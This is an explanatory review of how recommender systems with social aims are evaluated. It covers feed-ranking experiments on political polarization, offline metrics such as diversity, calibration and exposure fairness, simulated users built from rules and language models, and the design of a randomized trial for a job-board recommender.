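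The experience index is based on whether people said that, in the past two weeks, they had made a meaningful connection on each platform, learned something useful, seen something that affected them badly, or seen content that was bad for the world. Its fall means that people reported worse experiences overall. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* suggests two reasons. The team had not tested the rankers on users while developing them, and more news about the other side may be depressing.

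In the published averages for all five rankers, time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 on X. Participants spent about 5.6 minutes a day on Facebook, 3 on X and 1.8 on Reddit in the browser, so the changes are roughly 7% to 11%. But these averages are nearly identical to those in the paper's supplement for the two reordering rankers alone, which may be a mistake. A simple average of the five separate results gives a rise of only 0.13 minutes on X.

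The separate results support the more modest claim that a less divisive feed can hold people's attention on some platforms. Time spent on X rose under four of the five rankers, while time spent on Facebook fell under four.

### Did each ranker's score predict its effect?

The experiment is also a rough test of the scores. The table shows each ranker's results, with polarization and experience in standard deviations and time in minutes a day.

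| Ranker | Affective polarization | Good experiences | Time on X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | +0.15 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | +0.48* |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | −0.51* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | +0.36* |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | +0.19 |

Uprank Bridging shows that a technically good score doesn't guarantee a social effect. Given one comment that human raters thought had a constructive quality and one they thought lacked it, Jigsaw's software scored the right one higher 86–96% of the time, depending on the quality. The ranker also moved posts by about 15 places in a list of 50, but polarization didn't fall by a detectable amount. The software's accuracy at recognizing respectful posts doesn't establish that those posts make readers feel more respect, which only a survey of the readers could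 test.

Polarization did fall when the ranker also penalized divisive and toxic posts, which fits the results of Piccardi and colleagues. Trust in other people rose as well. The difference between the two reordering rankers could be due to chance, so it doesn't establish that removing hostility matters more than adding kindness.

Diverse Approval comes closest to the textbook form of bridging and had the smallest estimated effect on polarization. Its score was a language model's prediction of what average partisans would like, and the team didn't systematically check those predictions against what real Democrats and Republicans liked. The model was supposed to pick posts that both would find engaging, yet people spent half a minute less per day on X. The small effect may therefore be due to poor predictions rather than to the idea of bridging.

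The Challenging Stereotypes ranker was designed to correct exaggerated beliefs about political opponents. The survey measured one such belief, the extent to which people thought the other side supported violence. Under this ranker it rose by 0.072 standard deviations, the opposite of what the theory predicts, though the rise was significant only at the 10% level.

Add News was meant to increase news knowledge. It showed people more news, but their scores on a quiz about recent headlines did not improve and, if anything, fell slightly. It also produced the largest estimated fall in polarization and the largest fall in good experiences. An earlier experiment also found that people became slightly less polarized after subscribing on Facebook to news outlets from the other political side.

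Four of the rankers were meant to reduce polarization, but only one clearly did. The other three may have too. The 95% confidence interval for Uprank Bridging, for example, runs from a fall of about 0.05 to a rise of about 0.02, so its true effect could be as large as that of the most successful ranker. Nobody could have used the quality of the rankers' scores or the plausibility of their theories to predict which ones would have clear effects.

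A stricter test would compare how much each ranker improved the posts people saw with how much those people's attitudes changed. Stray and colleagues have left the analysis of those posts' toxicity to a companion study.

### Bluesky and a three-post feed

The social network Bluesky lets outsiders build feeds, so researchers can write their own ranking algorithm instead of altering one they can't inspect. Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* describes an experiment by William Brady and colleagues with 2,000 American users over the eight weeks surrounding the 2024 election. The researchers randomly assigned users to a chronological feed, an engagement-based feed modelled on those of large platforms, or a feed they call "diversified extremity".

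The third feed reduces the influence of the few accounts that post most often and most aggressively. Northwestern also says that it lowers the chance of seeing toxic posts and raises the chance of seeing constructive ones. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), from the university's business school, instead describes the algorithm as limiting extreme users without evaluating content. A fall in toxicity would be an informative result if the algorithm limited only accounts, but it would be almost guaranteed if the algorithm also demoted toxic posts.

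Compared with the chronological feed, the engagement-based feed increased moral outrage and political content by about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. People with this feed came to see their network as more hostile to the other side. The diversified feed showed less outrage and toxicity than the engagement-based one, and after the election its users said they enjoyed Bluesky more.

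The hostility in this result is what people perceived in others, which can change even if their own feelings don't. Kellogg Insight reports that users of the engagement-based feed thought their network was less tolerant of toxic posts than it really was, perhaps because they also saw others pushing back. This is unexpected, since seeing more toxic posts might make people think that toxicity is acceptable. A quotation in Northwestern's account implies the reverse error, that users thought their network was more tolerant than it was. In both accounts, the engagement-based feed made people's perceptions less accurate.

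An earlier set of laboratory studies shows that reducing divisive posts in a feed does not ensure that people perceive others' views accurately. In *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning*, 7,295 participants used simulated social media. An engagement-based feed made moral and emotional political posts seem more common than they were. A bridging algorithm reduced the number of these posts, but people then underestimated how common some of them were. Removing as many divisive posts as possible therefore goes too far if the goal is to give people an accurate picture of what others think.

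Researchers in Copenhagen, Dresden and Berlin tested bridging with real votes instead of a model's predictions. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs* explains the method. First, 500 Americans, half liberal and half conservative, voted on 72 short posts about six topics. Another 1,000 people then stated their beliefs on those topics, read feeds of three posts, and stated their beliefs again. The researchers chose the posts in one of five ways:

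- at random
- by total engagement
- by approval from the reader's own political side
- by approval from both sides (bridging)
- by how much they were expected to improve the accuracy of the group's beliefs

Posts that the reader's own side approved of led to the most polarized and least accurate beliefs. Readers also found these posts more insightful, so a platform that judged its feed by user ratings would have favoured them. Bridging brought liberals and conservatives closer on some topics but not all. The ranking designed for accuracy improved accuracy compared with both random and engagement-based selection.

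Two alternative scores at least partly achieved their purpose in this experiment. The conditions were unusually favourable, since people answered immediately after reading and had no other posts to distract them. Polarization here means disagreement about an issue, so the results don't show that anyone came to like their opponents better.

### How much do small effects matter?

An effect of 0.027 standard deviations is very small for any one person. If polarization scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person with an altered feed has a lower score than a randomly chosen person without one about 51% of the time. Single interventions, such as a conversation with a supporter of the other party, reduce the thermometer gap by an average of 5.4 degrees, according to a review cited by Stray and colleagues. But those effects tend to fade, while a platform can change its ranking for everyone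 and leave the change in place.

Stray and colleagues point out that affective polarization in the United States has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year in recent decades, so a change of 1.5 degrees equals about two and a half years of growth. This helps to show the scale of the change, but not whether it would matter. The average could mean that everybody's feelings shifted slightly, or that one person in twenty shifted by 30 degrees and nobody else changed. The value of a degree on the thermometer is also less obvious than that of a 0.6% rise in employment from a job recommender, because the employment benefit consists of particular people with jobs.

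Affective polarization is itself partly a proxy. People worry about it because they expect it to lead to violence or the erosion of democracy, but researchers disagree about how strong those links are. In the six-month experiment, there was no sign that the rankers reduced support for partisan violence. The estimated effect was a slight increase, and the 95% confidence interval rules out a fall of more than about 0.02 standard deviations.

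The experiment probably understates what a platform could achieve. The extension didn't work on phones, where people do most of their scrolling. Participants saw altered feeds for roughly ten minutes a day, although about half said they spent more than 90 minutes a day on social media. Altering feeds for more of that time might produce a larger effect, but probably not in proportion. In the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, people kept X open for an average of 44 minutes a day, and their feelings towards the other party still changed by only about two degrees.

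The participants were also unusual. They used social media on a computer and agreed to let researchers alter their feeds. Fewer than 4% of the people who began the screening survey for the six-month experiment ended up in the sample, 62% of which leaned Democratic. Piccardi and colleagues admitted only people whose feeds were at least 5% political, which excluded about a quarter of those they screened. The average effect on all users of a platform could well be smaller.

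How people who write posts would adapt is the least certain part, since only a few thousand people had new feeds. Stray and colleagues expect a platform-wide change to have a larger effect, because people who become less hostile would share posts that are less hostile, and writers would be more constructive. But writers might learn to add a personal story or a polite question to the same attacks, which would raise a post's bridging score without making it more conciliatory.

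## Can other offline metrics or simulated users replace a social measurement?

Experiments that measure social outcomes are slow and expensive. The six-month test of five feed rankers needed more than 9,000 volunteers, and most of the rankers' effects are still uncertain. Researchers have therefore looked for cheaper substitutes. Some calculate other properties of a recommended list, such as how varied it is or how evenly it treats suppliers, and others replace the people in an experiment with simulated users.

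Neither other offline metrics nor simulated users can yet replace a measurement of employment or polarization. The metrics describe the recommended list and don't measure what happens to the people who receive it. Simulated users respond to lists, but researchers have checked those responses mainly against ratings, clicks and page visits.

### Diversity and novelty

The usual measure of variety is intra-list diversity. Felfernig, Garber and colleagues (2025), in *Sustainability Evaluation Metrics for Recommender Systems*, define it as:

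intra-list diversity = 1 − average similarity between pairs of items on the list

Suppose a job-seeker's list contains two hospital nursing jobs and one school job. The nursing jobs have a similarity of 0.9 to each other, and each has a similarity of 0.3 to the school job. The average similarity across the three pairs is 0.5, so the diversity is also 0.5. If a third nursing job just like the other two replaced the school job, diversity would fall to 0.1.

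A diversity score depends on how similarity is defined. News recommenders usually compare the words or topics of articles, so a list with a football report, a recipe and a phone review counts as diverse. Three articles in which different parties argue about the same housing bill would score low, even though an editor who wants readers to see different opinions would prefer them.

*Recommenders with a mission* (Vrijenhoek, Möller and colleagues, 2020) defines novelty as the likelihood that the user has never seen an item before. A common way to increase it is to recommend less popular items, which fewer people know about. A novelty score addresses a weakness of recall, which gives credit only for items that users found anyway. But it doesn't distinguish between a vacancy that a job-seeker overlooked and one they haven't seen because they avoid that kind of work.

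There are good reasons to want a varied list, but a diversity score would rise whether or not the added variety helped. Wider job searches seemed useful in the Swedish trial, while in France applicants were less likely to succeed outside their own occupation.

### Calibration

A diverse list may have little to do with a particular person's tastes. Calibration compares the mix of items on a list with the mix in that person's history. The standard formula, which *Calibrated Recommendations* traces to a 2018 paper by Harald Steck, measures the mismatch:

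miscalibration = sum over genres of p × log(p / q)

Here p is a genre's share of the user's history and q is its share of the list. If the list leaves out a genre, q is 0 and the formula fails. Researchers therefore mix a little of the history into the list's shares before using them:

adjusted q = 0.99 × q + 0.01 × p

Take a user whose history is 70% drama and 30% documentary and whose list is all drama. The adjusted shares are 0.997 for drama and 0.003 for documentary. With natural logarithms:

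miscalibration = 0.7 × log(0.7 / 0.997) + 0.3 × log(0.3 / 0.003) = −0.25 + 1.38 = 1.13

Adding a single documentary removes most of the mismatch.

| List of ten films | Miscalibration |
|---|---|
| 10 dramas | 1.13 |
| 9 dramas, 1 documentary | 0.15 |
| 7 dramas, 3 documentaries | 0 |
| 5 dramas, 5 documentaries | 0.08 |

The figure of 1.13 depends on the 0.01 in the adjustment, which is only a convention. With 0.001, the all-drama list would score 1.82.

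Most systems calibrate by reordering the output of an ordinary recommender. They take its top candidates, often 100 of them, and look for the list with the highest value of:

(1 − λ) × total predicted relevance − λ × miscalibration

Suppose the weakest drama on the all-drama list has a predicted relevance of 0.6 and the best documentary has 0.4. Swapping them reduces relevance by 0.2 and miscalibration by 0.98, so the system makes the swap if λ is above about 0.17. Designers usually try several values of λ and choose one that balances the two scores.

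Calibration is valuable to anyone who thinks a recommender shouldn't reduce people to their main interest, but it treats their past mix of interests as the right one. The survey points out that calibration can make lists less diverse for people who have only watched one kind of film, and that it could preserve existing bias on job platforms. For example, if a site has mostly shown women part-time jobs, their clicks will lean towards part-time work, and a calibrated list will continue the pattern.

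Evidence about the effects of calibration is limited because most of the 53 papers in the survey relied on offline evaluation. The only online experiment gave less popular items more exposure without lowering the click-through rate, which addressed a company's worry about losing engagement. In a user study with 500 participants, calibration steered people towards less popular and lower-budget films without making them think worse of the recommendations. Participants noticed that the lists were fairer only when the system told them. Such studies can show whether people accept calibrated lists, but not whether small film-makers earn more or viewers' tastes broaden.

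### Fairness of exposure

Exposure fairness concerns the people who supply the items. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems*, a doctoral thesis by Theresia Rampisela, explains that fairness towards items usually depends on how much exposure they receive. Exposure can be calculated with the same discount as nDCG. An employer in first place on 100 users' lists would then get 100 units of exposure, while an employer in fifth place on those lists would get 39. A fairness measure summarizes how evenly the system distributes these units, or how well they match the items' relevance. If relevance comes from held-out items, a measure that matches exposure to relevance has the same problems as the log.

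Many of the measures also have mathematical flaws. Some require division by zero in certain cases, and one can give every possible set of recommendations a perfect fairness score. Others have a best score that no recommender can reach. Suppose a site shows 3 of its 1,000 vacancies to each of 10 users. The most even distribution possible shows 30 vacancies once each and leaves 970 unseen, which gives a Gini coefficient of 0.97, close to the most unequal score possible. That score makes the site look very unfair, although no system could have distributed the 30 places more evenly.

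The thesis proposes corrections for some of these flaws and finds that others can't be fixed. Even a flawless measure would show only how often people could have seen an item. In the Swedish trial, vacancies given extra exposure received more applications, but hiring did not rise significantly.

### Normative diversity

An editor who wants diverse recommendations has to decide what the diversity is for. Vrijenhoek, Möller and colleagues start from four theories of democracy:

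- **Liberal:** people know best what they want to read, so a recommender should follow their interests.
- **Participatory:** citizens need to know about the same main issues, and the news should reflect how common each opinion is in society.
- **Deliberative:** people should meet different opinions on equal terms and in a calm tone.
- **Critical:** the news should favour voices that usually go unheard, and emotional writing is welcome.

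The researchers propose five metrics, whose targets depend on the theory. Calibration covers reading level as well as topic. Fragmentation measures how little the stories shown to different users overlap, and activation measures how emotional the articles are. Representation measures the mix of opinions, and alternative voices measures how often members of minorities appear.

Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues (2022), in *RADio*, put these ideas on a common scale from 0 to 1. They compare a distribution p, which can serve as the target, with the list's distribution q. If m is the average of the two, the distance is:

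distance = √(H(m) − ½H(p) − ½H(q)), where H(p) = −sum of p × log₂ p

A distance of 0 means that the distributions are identical, and 1 means that they have nothing in common.

Suppose 80% of the available articles about a housing bill support it and 20% oppose it. The participatory target is the same 80:20 mix, the deliberative target is 50:50, and the critical target reverses the mix to 20:80. The table shows how far three possible lists are from each target.

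| Supporting : opposing | Participatory | Deliberative | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80:20 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| 50:50 | 0.27 | 0 | 0.27 |
| 20:80 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0 |

Each list is perfect under one theory, and no calculation can show which theory is right. In a longer version of the paper, Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues (2024) write that no single standard defines a good news recommender, and they leave the choice of theory to the media organization.

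RADio also weights articles by position, giving the article at rank r a weight of 1/r. If a list of five contains one opposing article, that article carries 44% of the total weight if ranked first and 9% if ranked last.

These metrics make explicit a value judgement that intra-list diversity hides in the choice of similarity measure, but they still rely on assumptions about readers. The activation metric, for instance, uses software to estimate how strongly an article's wording expresses emotion. The 2020 paper acknowledges that it has no direct way to measure an article's impact, so it assumes that emotional articles cause similarly strong emotions in readers and that these emotions make them more willing to act.

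Experiments give reason to test such assumptions. The ranker that added reliable news to people's feeds gave them a more informative mix, but these people did no better on a quiz about recent headlines. Adding hostile posts to people's feeds on X made them angrier and made them feel colder towards the other party. A critical recommender that favours emotional articles might therefore increase political participation, polarization or both, and its activation score would be the same in each case.

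### Sustainability metrics

Felfernig and colleagues propose metrics for environmental, social and economic goals. Many measure properties of the items on a list, such as their average carbon footprint or the share from local businesses. A site can calculate these before showing the list to anyone, but it needs reliable data about the items, which is often missing.

Recommending lower-carbon travel doesn't always reduce emissions. Suppose a travel site replaces a flight that emits 200 kg of carbon dioxide with a train journey that emits 20 kg. The footprint of the recommendation falls by 180 kg. If the user takes the train, actual emissions fall by the same amount if they would otherwise have flown, but rise by 20 kg if they would otherwise have stayed at home.

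Some of the other metrics do compare outcomes with and without a recommender:

energy savings = (energy use without recommender − energy use with it) / energy use without recommender

The proposed health metric compares people who use a recommender with people who don't, and a log of past choices can't supply both figures. If users of a fitness app walk 9,000 steps a day and other people walk 6,000, the formula gives an improvement of 50%. This is the right kind of comparison, but active people may be more likely to install the app, so researchers would need random assignment or another way to make the groups comparable.

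Sometimes the goal is a property of the list itself. For example, a public broadcaster might promise to give each political party equal space on its homepage, whatever effect this has on voters. Anyone with the homepage data can then use an exposure metric to check directly whether the broadcaster kept its promise. A recommender's electricity use also has an environmental impact, and operators can measure that use without knowing how anyone responded to the recommendations.

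### When the best recommendation is none

Most metrics assume that the system should recommend something. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* argues that an app suggesting places to visit should sometimes leave people to choose for themselves. A trip costs time and money that nobody can recover if the place disappoints, so the proposal judges a recommendation by its net utility:

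net utility = benefit of the activity − travel cost

It considers two rules for filtering recommendations. One permits a recommendation only if the chance that its net utility is at least zero reaches a set threshold. The other permits it only if the expected regret is below a set limit:

regret = net utility of the best available option − net utility of the recommended option

Suppose a user could visit either of these places.

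| Option | Benefit | Travel cost | Net utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant across town | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Café nearby | 6 | 1 | 5 |

A system that ranks places by benefit alone recommends the restaurant. If the system is confident about the numbers, the first rule permits this, because the trip is worth making. The regret is 3, so the second rule blocks the restaurant if the limit is lower. The system then recommends the highest-ranked place that passes, or nothing if none does.

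The proposal accounts for what people would do without a recommendation, which recall leaves out. But the regret formula compares the recommendation with the best option that exists, which someone choosing alone might never find. A recommendation can therefore fail the regret rule and still be better than what the user would have chosen.

The paper tests the rules on 250 simulated travellers in an invented city. The recommenders learn from 59 days of trips, and the results are for the 60th day, averaged over five runs. Researchers can run the same simulated day with and without recommendations, which is impossible with real people. In the table, "harmed" means the recommended trip was worse than the one the traveller took in the run without recommendations.

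| Policy | Average net utility | Trips with negative utility | Travellers harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recommendations | 0.052 | 41.5% | – |
| Conventional recommender | 0.089 | 36.7% | 39.7% |
| At least a 60% chance of non-negative utility | 0.231 | 24.8% | 32.2% |
| Limited regret | 0.242 | 22.8% | 31.3% |
| Perfect knowledge of preferences | 0.377 | 17.6% | 27.8% |

The conventional recommender harmed almost as many travellers as it helped (43.8%). The regret rule closed about half of the gap between the conventional recommender and perfect knowledge, although the paper's text describes the improvement as roughly two-thirds.

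The filters had an advantage they wouldn't have in a real city. The researchers wrote the equation that determines how much each simulated traveller benefits from a trip, and the filters estimate the quantities in that equation. Real travellers' satisfaction may depend on other things. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't validated the simulated travellers' preferences or willingness to follow recommendations against data on individual behaviour.

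### Simulated users built from rules

The simulated travellers follow rules that the researchers wrote, as do the simulated users in most of the earlier work on networks and feedback. In *Multistakeholder Impacts of Profile Portability in a Recommender Ecosystem*, for example, Buhayh, Canel and colleagues (2026) use such a simulator, SMORES, to study what happens when people switch between competing recommenders and either take their data with them or leave it behind.

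SMORES gives each simulated user a set of genre preferences based on real data about films, books or games. A recommender then offers the user a list, and the program scores each item by how well its genres match the user's preferences. It converts the scores into probabilities and picks an item. Leaving out some scaling, the formula is:

probability of choosing an item = e^(its score) / sum of e^(score) over the list

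If a user has preferences of 0.7 for drama and 0.3 for documentary, and the list contains one of each, the user picks the drama about 60% of the time. The user's utility is a running average of how well the lists match their preferences. If utility falls below 0.2, the user considers switching to another recommender. The utility of the people who supply items is the number of clicks they receive.

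"Utility" in this simulator is therefore a form of predictive relevance, and it can conflict with the other offline metrics. For the user above, a list of ten dramas has an average match of 0.70, while a list of seven dramas and three documentaries has an average of 0.58. The all-drama list scores higher, although it had by far the worst calibration score in the earlier table. Neither number shows which list a real person would be glad to have received.

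A simulator with simple rules is useful for finding out how a harm might arise, because researchers can change one assumption at a time and see which results depend on it.

### Simulated users built from language models

Newer simulators use a language model to play each user. *SimUSER* (Bougie and Watanabe, 2025) starts with a real person's film ratings. The model summarizes the person's tastes from 50 films and proposes five possible personas, each with an age, occupation and personality. It then rates films as each persona would, and the researchers keep the persona whose ratings most clearly favor films from the person's own history over films from other people's histories.

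The simulated user then browses pages of four films. It has a memory of past choices, a network of links between users and films, and descriptions of the films' posters. On each page, the model chooses what to watch, rates it, and estimates the user's satisfaction, tiredness and mood, then moves to the next page or leaves. Language models tend to be too positive, so the researchers also tell the model how picky the user is, based on the real person's average rating.

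Bougie and Watanabe checked SimUSER in several ways. In a test where the real person had watched half of the films, the simulated users correctly classified 79% of them as watched or unwatched. Another language model rated how human their behaviour seemed, with an average score of 4.41 out of 5. The researchers also calculated nDCG and F1, which combines precision and recall, from both the real log and the simulated users' choices.

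| Score and source | Matrix factorization | MultVAE | LightGCN |
|---|---|---|---|
| nDCG at 10, real log | 0.226 | 0.288 | 0.423 |
| nDCG at 10, simulated choices | 0.213 | 0.278 | 0.465 |
| F1 at 10, real log | 0.165 | 0.180 | 0.227 |
| F1 at 10, simulated choices | 0.144 | 0.189 | 0.255 |

The scores are close and rank the three recommenders in the same order. With only three recommenders, a random ordering would match one time in six.

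Comparisons with real experiments are more informative. Bougie and Watanabe compared simulators' predictions with the results of 55 A/B tests of food recommendations, in which the main outcome was how many pages people visited. SimUSER's predictions correlated better with the results than those of two earlier simulators. They also used SimUSER to choose a recommender's settings, and report that people visited an average of 3.87 pages with these settings, compared with 3.26 with settings chosen using nDCG. This is good evidence that simulated users can help a company increase engagement.

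*Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (2026) describes simulated users with a more realistic daily life. Its checks include held-out ratings, recorded actions and their timing, and A/B tests of food recommendations. These outcomes are also kinds of engagement.

### Satisfied with poor recommendations

Simulated users can look realistic and still give misleading answers. In *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested SimUSER and an earlier simulator, Agent4Rec. Both give the model a user's activity level, which should affect how long the user browses but not what the user likes. The researchers described low-activity users to the model as highly active. They also varied how many of the 20 recommended films came from the top of the recommender's ranking and how many from the bottom. The table shows average satisfaction out of ten.

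| Simulator and activity | Half of the list from the top | A tenth of the list from the top |
|---|---|---|
| Agent4Rec, low activity | 3.18 | 3.06 |
| Agent4Rec, high activity | 7.44 | 6.51 |
| SimUSER, low activity | 4.85 | 3.89 |
| SimUSER, high activity | 7.12 | 6.03 |

In both simulators, highly active users were more satisfied with the poor list than less active users were with the better one. In contrast, real people who rate more films give lower ratings on average. The simulated users seem to accept films they wouldn't like because the model has to keep them browsing.

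Satisfaction still fell in every row when the list got worse. A comparison of two recommenders may therefore be correct if both face the same simulated users, but it could easily be wrong if one simulated group is more active than the other. Kim and colleagues propose that the model compare each page with the user's usual tastes before it predicts whether the user will continue.

Simulated users can also be too agreeable outside recommendation. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 language-model simulators with 451 people who used AI agents to complete tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative and rarely showed realistic frustration, so the agents succeeded more often with them than with real people. The simulated users also gave more positive feedback. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) notes that few studies have directly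 compared simulated and human behaviour in interactive settings.

### What validation would require

Agreement with nDCG shows that a simulator can reproduce the preferences in a log, but it can't show what happens to people after they choose, because the log doesn't contain that information. Two simulators could have users who click on exactly the same posts, but in one, reading an angry post makes people dislike their opponents more, and in the other it has no effect. The simulators would have identical nDCG and F1 scores but predict different effects of a feed on polarization. Comparing them with A/B tests of clicks or page visits wouldn't show which one is right either.

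Validating a simulator by its agreement with nDCG is also circular, since people want simulators partly because they doubt that nDCG identifies the best recommender. A simulator that always ranks systems in the same order as nDCG doesn't help anyone choose between them, and when the two rankings differ, their past agreement is no reason to believe the simulator's.

To validate a simulator for employment, researchers would need one in which employers choose between applicants and vacancies run out, and would have to compare its predictions with experiments that measured employment. The important prediction is the recommender's effect, because a simulator might correctly predict that half of all job-seekers will find work and still be wrong about whether the recommender raises or lowers that share.

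Matching one experiment would be weak evidence, because designers can adjust a simulator until it gives the known answer. A better test would be to fix all the settings and then predict the results of several experiments that weren't used to build the simulator, including some that found no effect. A simulator that predicts benefits from every sensible recommender would look accurate on the Swedish trial, but it would fail on the French platform that had no effect on employment.

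A simulation can answer questions about equal access only if its predictions are accurate for each group. In SimUSER, younger simulated users interacted with the system more than older ones, which may reflect real behaviour or a stereotype in the language model. Bougie and Watanabe warn that simulated users could reinforce stereotypes and say they should not replace real people in studies and design.

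Some parts of a simulation are easier to validate than others. The New York school simulation could copy the city's rules for assigning places, but only a trial with real families could show how recommendations changed where students applied.

Language models create a further difficulty because their training data may include the results of published experiments. A model might reproduce the published finding that recommendations raised employment in Sweden instead of deriving it from the behaviour of its simulated job-seekers. Researchers could avoid this by using the larger trial of Vadore, which is still under way, and publishing a simulator's predictions for all four groups before the employment results appear.

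## How should a recommender with a social aim be evaluated?

Suppose that 20,000 unemployed people a year use a city's job board, which lists vacancies by date, and the city wants a recommender to shorten unemployment. Neither recall nor a simulator can show whether a recommender does that, so the city will have to measure how long people stay unemployed. It will also have to plan the trial carefully beforehand, because a trial that is too small or tracks the wrong outcome can waste a year.

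Several groups of researchers have proposed ways to evaluate recommenders with a social aim. Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2023), in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, describe how large companies turn a value, such as diversity, into a product change. Burke, Adomavicius and colleagues (2025), in *De-centering the (Traditional) User*, explain how to take account of everyone a recommender affects. Jannach and colleagues, in *Recommender Systems for Good (RS4Good)*, call for long studies with real users and experts in the field concerned. Bauer, Said and Zangerle, in *Evaluation Perspectives of Recommender Systems*, report the proposals of a working group on long-term effects that met in 2024 at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science seminars.

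For the job board, these proposals add up to roughly six steps:

1. Name the outcome and the people it concerns.
2. Write down how a list of vacancies should change that outcome.
3. Use recall only to discard irrelevant recommenders.
4. Show the lists to job-seekers and employment advisers.
5. Run a randomized trial.
6. Keep a comparison group after the launch.

Burke and colleagues argue for their proposals using hypothetical examples, while Stray, Halevy and colleagues draw on what they saw at several large platforms. Neither group shows that teams who follow its advice build better recommenders.

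### Choosing the outcome

"Shorten unemployment" could mean several things. If the city measures the time until someone's first job, a recommender that steers people into two-week temporary jobs will do well, even if they are soon out of work again. If the city instead counts all the weeks a person is out of work in the year after they first use the board, it will include those later spells of unemployment.

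The city also needs employment records that cover more than its own site. Bied and colleagues warn that the French employment service may have no record of hires made outside it, so they added employers' official declarations of new hires where they could link them to a vacancy.

The evaluator must next decide whose unemployment counts. Burke and colleagues distinguish the consumers who receive recommendations, the providers who supply the items, and the organization that runs the system, as well as people further up and down the chain and third parties such as governments. On the city's board, job-seekers are the consumers and employers are the providers. These roles are reversed in the paper's recruitment example, where the software recommends candidates to recruiters. For that example, Burke and colleagues suggest measures including salary increases for job-seekers, the time companies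 take to fill a position, and the unemployment rate for the government.

Job-seekers who never visit the board still compete for the same vacancies, so the city should measure unemployment among all its registered unemployed residents, not only among the board's users.

Burke and colleagues recommend asking each group what it values, turning the answers into measurable goals, and checking with the same people that the metrics reflect those goals. The metrics may still conflict, as in this invented comparison.

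| Weeks of unemployment saved per person | Recommender A | Recommender B |
|---|---|---|
| All job-seekers | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Job-seekers over 50 | −0.2 | 0.6 |

A saves more time on average, but people over 50 spend longer out of work under A. The paper lists several ways to choose. The city could set a constraint, for example that no group may lose, which rules out A. It could instead add the two figures with a weight on the second, and B then scores higher if the weight is above 0.375. It could also look for systems that no rival beats on one measure without losing on another, but both A and B meet that test. Finally, it could have experts judge examples and train a model to imitate their judgements.

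All four methods need someone to decide how much the over-50s matter. The city should make that decision before the trial, when nobody knows which recommender the decision will favour.

### From a list to a job

Stray, Halevy and colleagues illustrate the second step with a news site that aims to make readers more tolerant by showing them more diverse articles. The plan assumes that readers see too little diversity and that seeing more will make them more tolerant. Evidence on both points is mixed, so the researchers advise designers to test the idea on users first and to look for backfire effects, in which people reject the opposing view.

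The job board's plan depends on more steps. The recommender has to show people suitable vacancies they would have missed, and they have to apply. Some applications must succeed, the new jobs must start sooner than the ones people would have found anyway, and other job-seekers must not end up worse off as a result. The city can measure something at each step, and if unemployment doesn't fall, it may be able to use these measurements to find out why. For example, a rise in applications with no rise in interviews would suggest that the recommender was listing jobs that people couldn't get.

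Recall can serve as a lenient filter before any job seeker sees a list, a use that *Recommender Systems for Good (RS4Good)* also accepts. The city might compare each recommender's recall with that of a simple rule, such as recommending the newest vacancies in the person's own occupation, and discard any recommender that scores far below the rule. The rest should go forward however they rank on recall. Before the city discards a recommender, an employment adviser should look at a sample of its lists, because the recommender may be finding good jobs in other occupations.

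A few dozen job-seekers can then look at lists based on their own records. They can say whether they had already seen each vacancy, whether they could do the job, and whether they would apply. Their comments may reveal problems that don't appear in a log, such as a night shift that ends before the first bus. The study can't show whether anyone will find work sooner, since people don't always apply for the jobs they say they would.

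If several recommenders remain, the city can compare them in small randomized experiments. Bied and colleagues call their two email experiments "beta-tests" for comparing and improving designs, and say they did not intend them to measure the effect of large-scale deployment. Clicks and applications are useful at this stage for choosing one recommender for the main trial.

### Randomizing people or whole markets

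The simplest trial would assign each user at random to the old list or the new recommender. But job-seekers compete, so this design can show a benefit where there is none. Suppose 1,000 people in one occupation are looking for work and 420 of them will find it within six months, whatever the board recommends. The city gives 500 of the 1,000 the new recommender, which helps them reach the vacancies first.

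| Group | In work after six months |
|---|---|
| People with the new recommender | 46% |
| People with the old list in the same market | 38% |
| People in a similar market where everyone has the old list | 42% |

The recommender has only changed who gets the jobs, since the average of 46% and 38% is the 42% employment that the market would have reached anyway. The difference of 8 percentage points between the first two rows is therefore not an increase in overall employment.

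This problem affects trials of other job services too. Researchers in France randomly assigned 43,977 job-seekers at 216 employment offices to one of three groups, two of which received intensive counselling. *Estimating treatment-effect heterogeneity across sites, in multi-site randomized experiments* (2024), which reanalyses the data, notes that people in different groups were looking for work in the same local markets. Those who received counselling may therefore have taken jobs that others would have got, and the trial can't show the programme's effect on the whole market.

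The remedy is cluster randomization, which assigns whole markets instead of individuals. The city could divide its job-seekers by occupation and district, so that all the cooks in one district get the new recommender while all the cooks in another keep the old list. It could also give the recommender to only some of the job-seekers in certain markets. Comparing those in the same markets who didn't get it with job-seekers in markets where nobody did would measure displacement directly. The larger Vadore trial uses a design of this kind.

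Cluster randomization works only if few people compete across the boundaries, and it needs a larger sample. People in one market share the same luck, such as a factory closure, so 100 of them provide less information than 100 people from different markets. The adjustment is:

people needed = people needed when randomizing individuals × (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of people per market and ρ is the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between markets. With 100 people per market and a ρ of only 0.01, the trial needs almost twice as many people.

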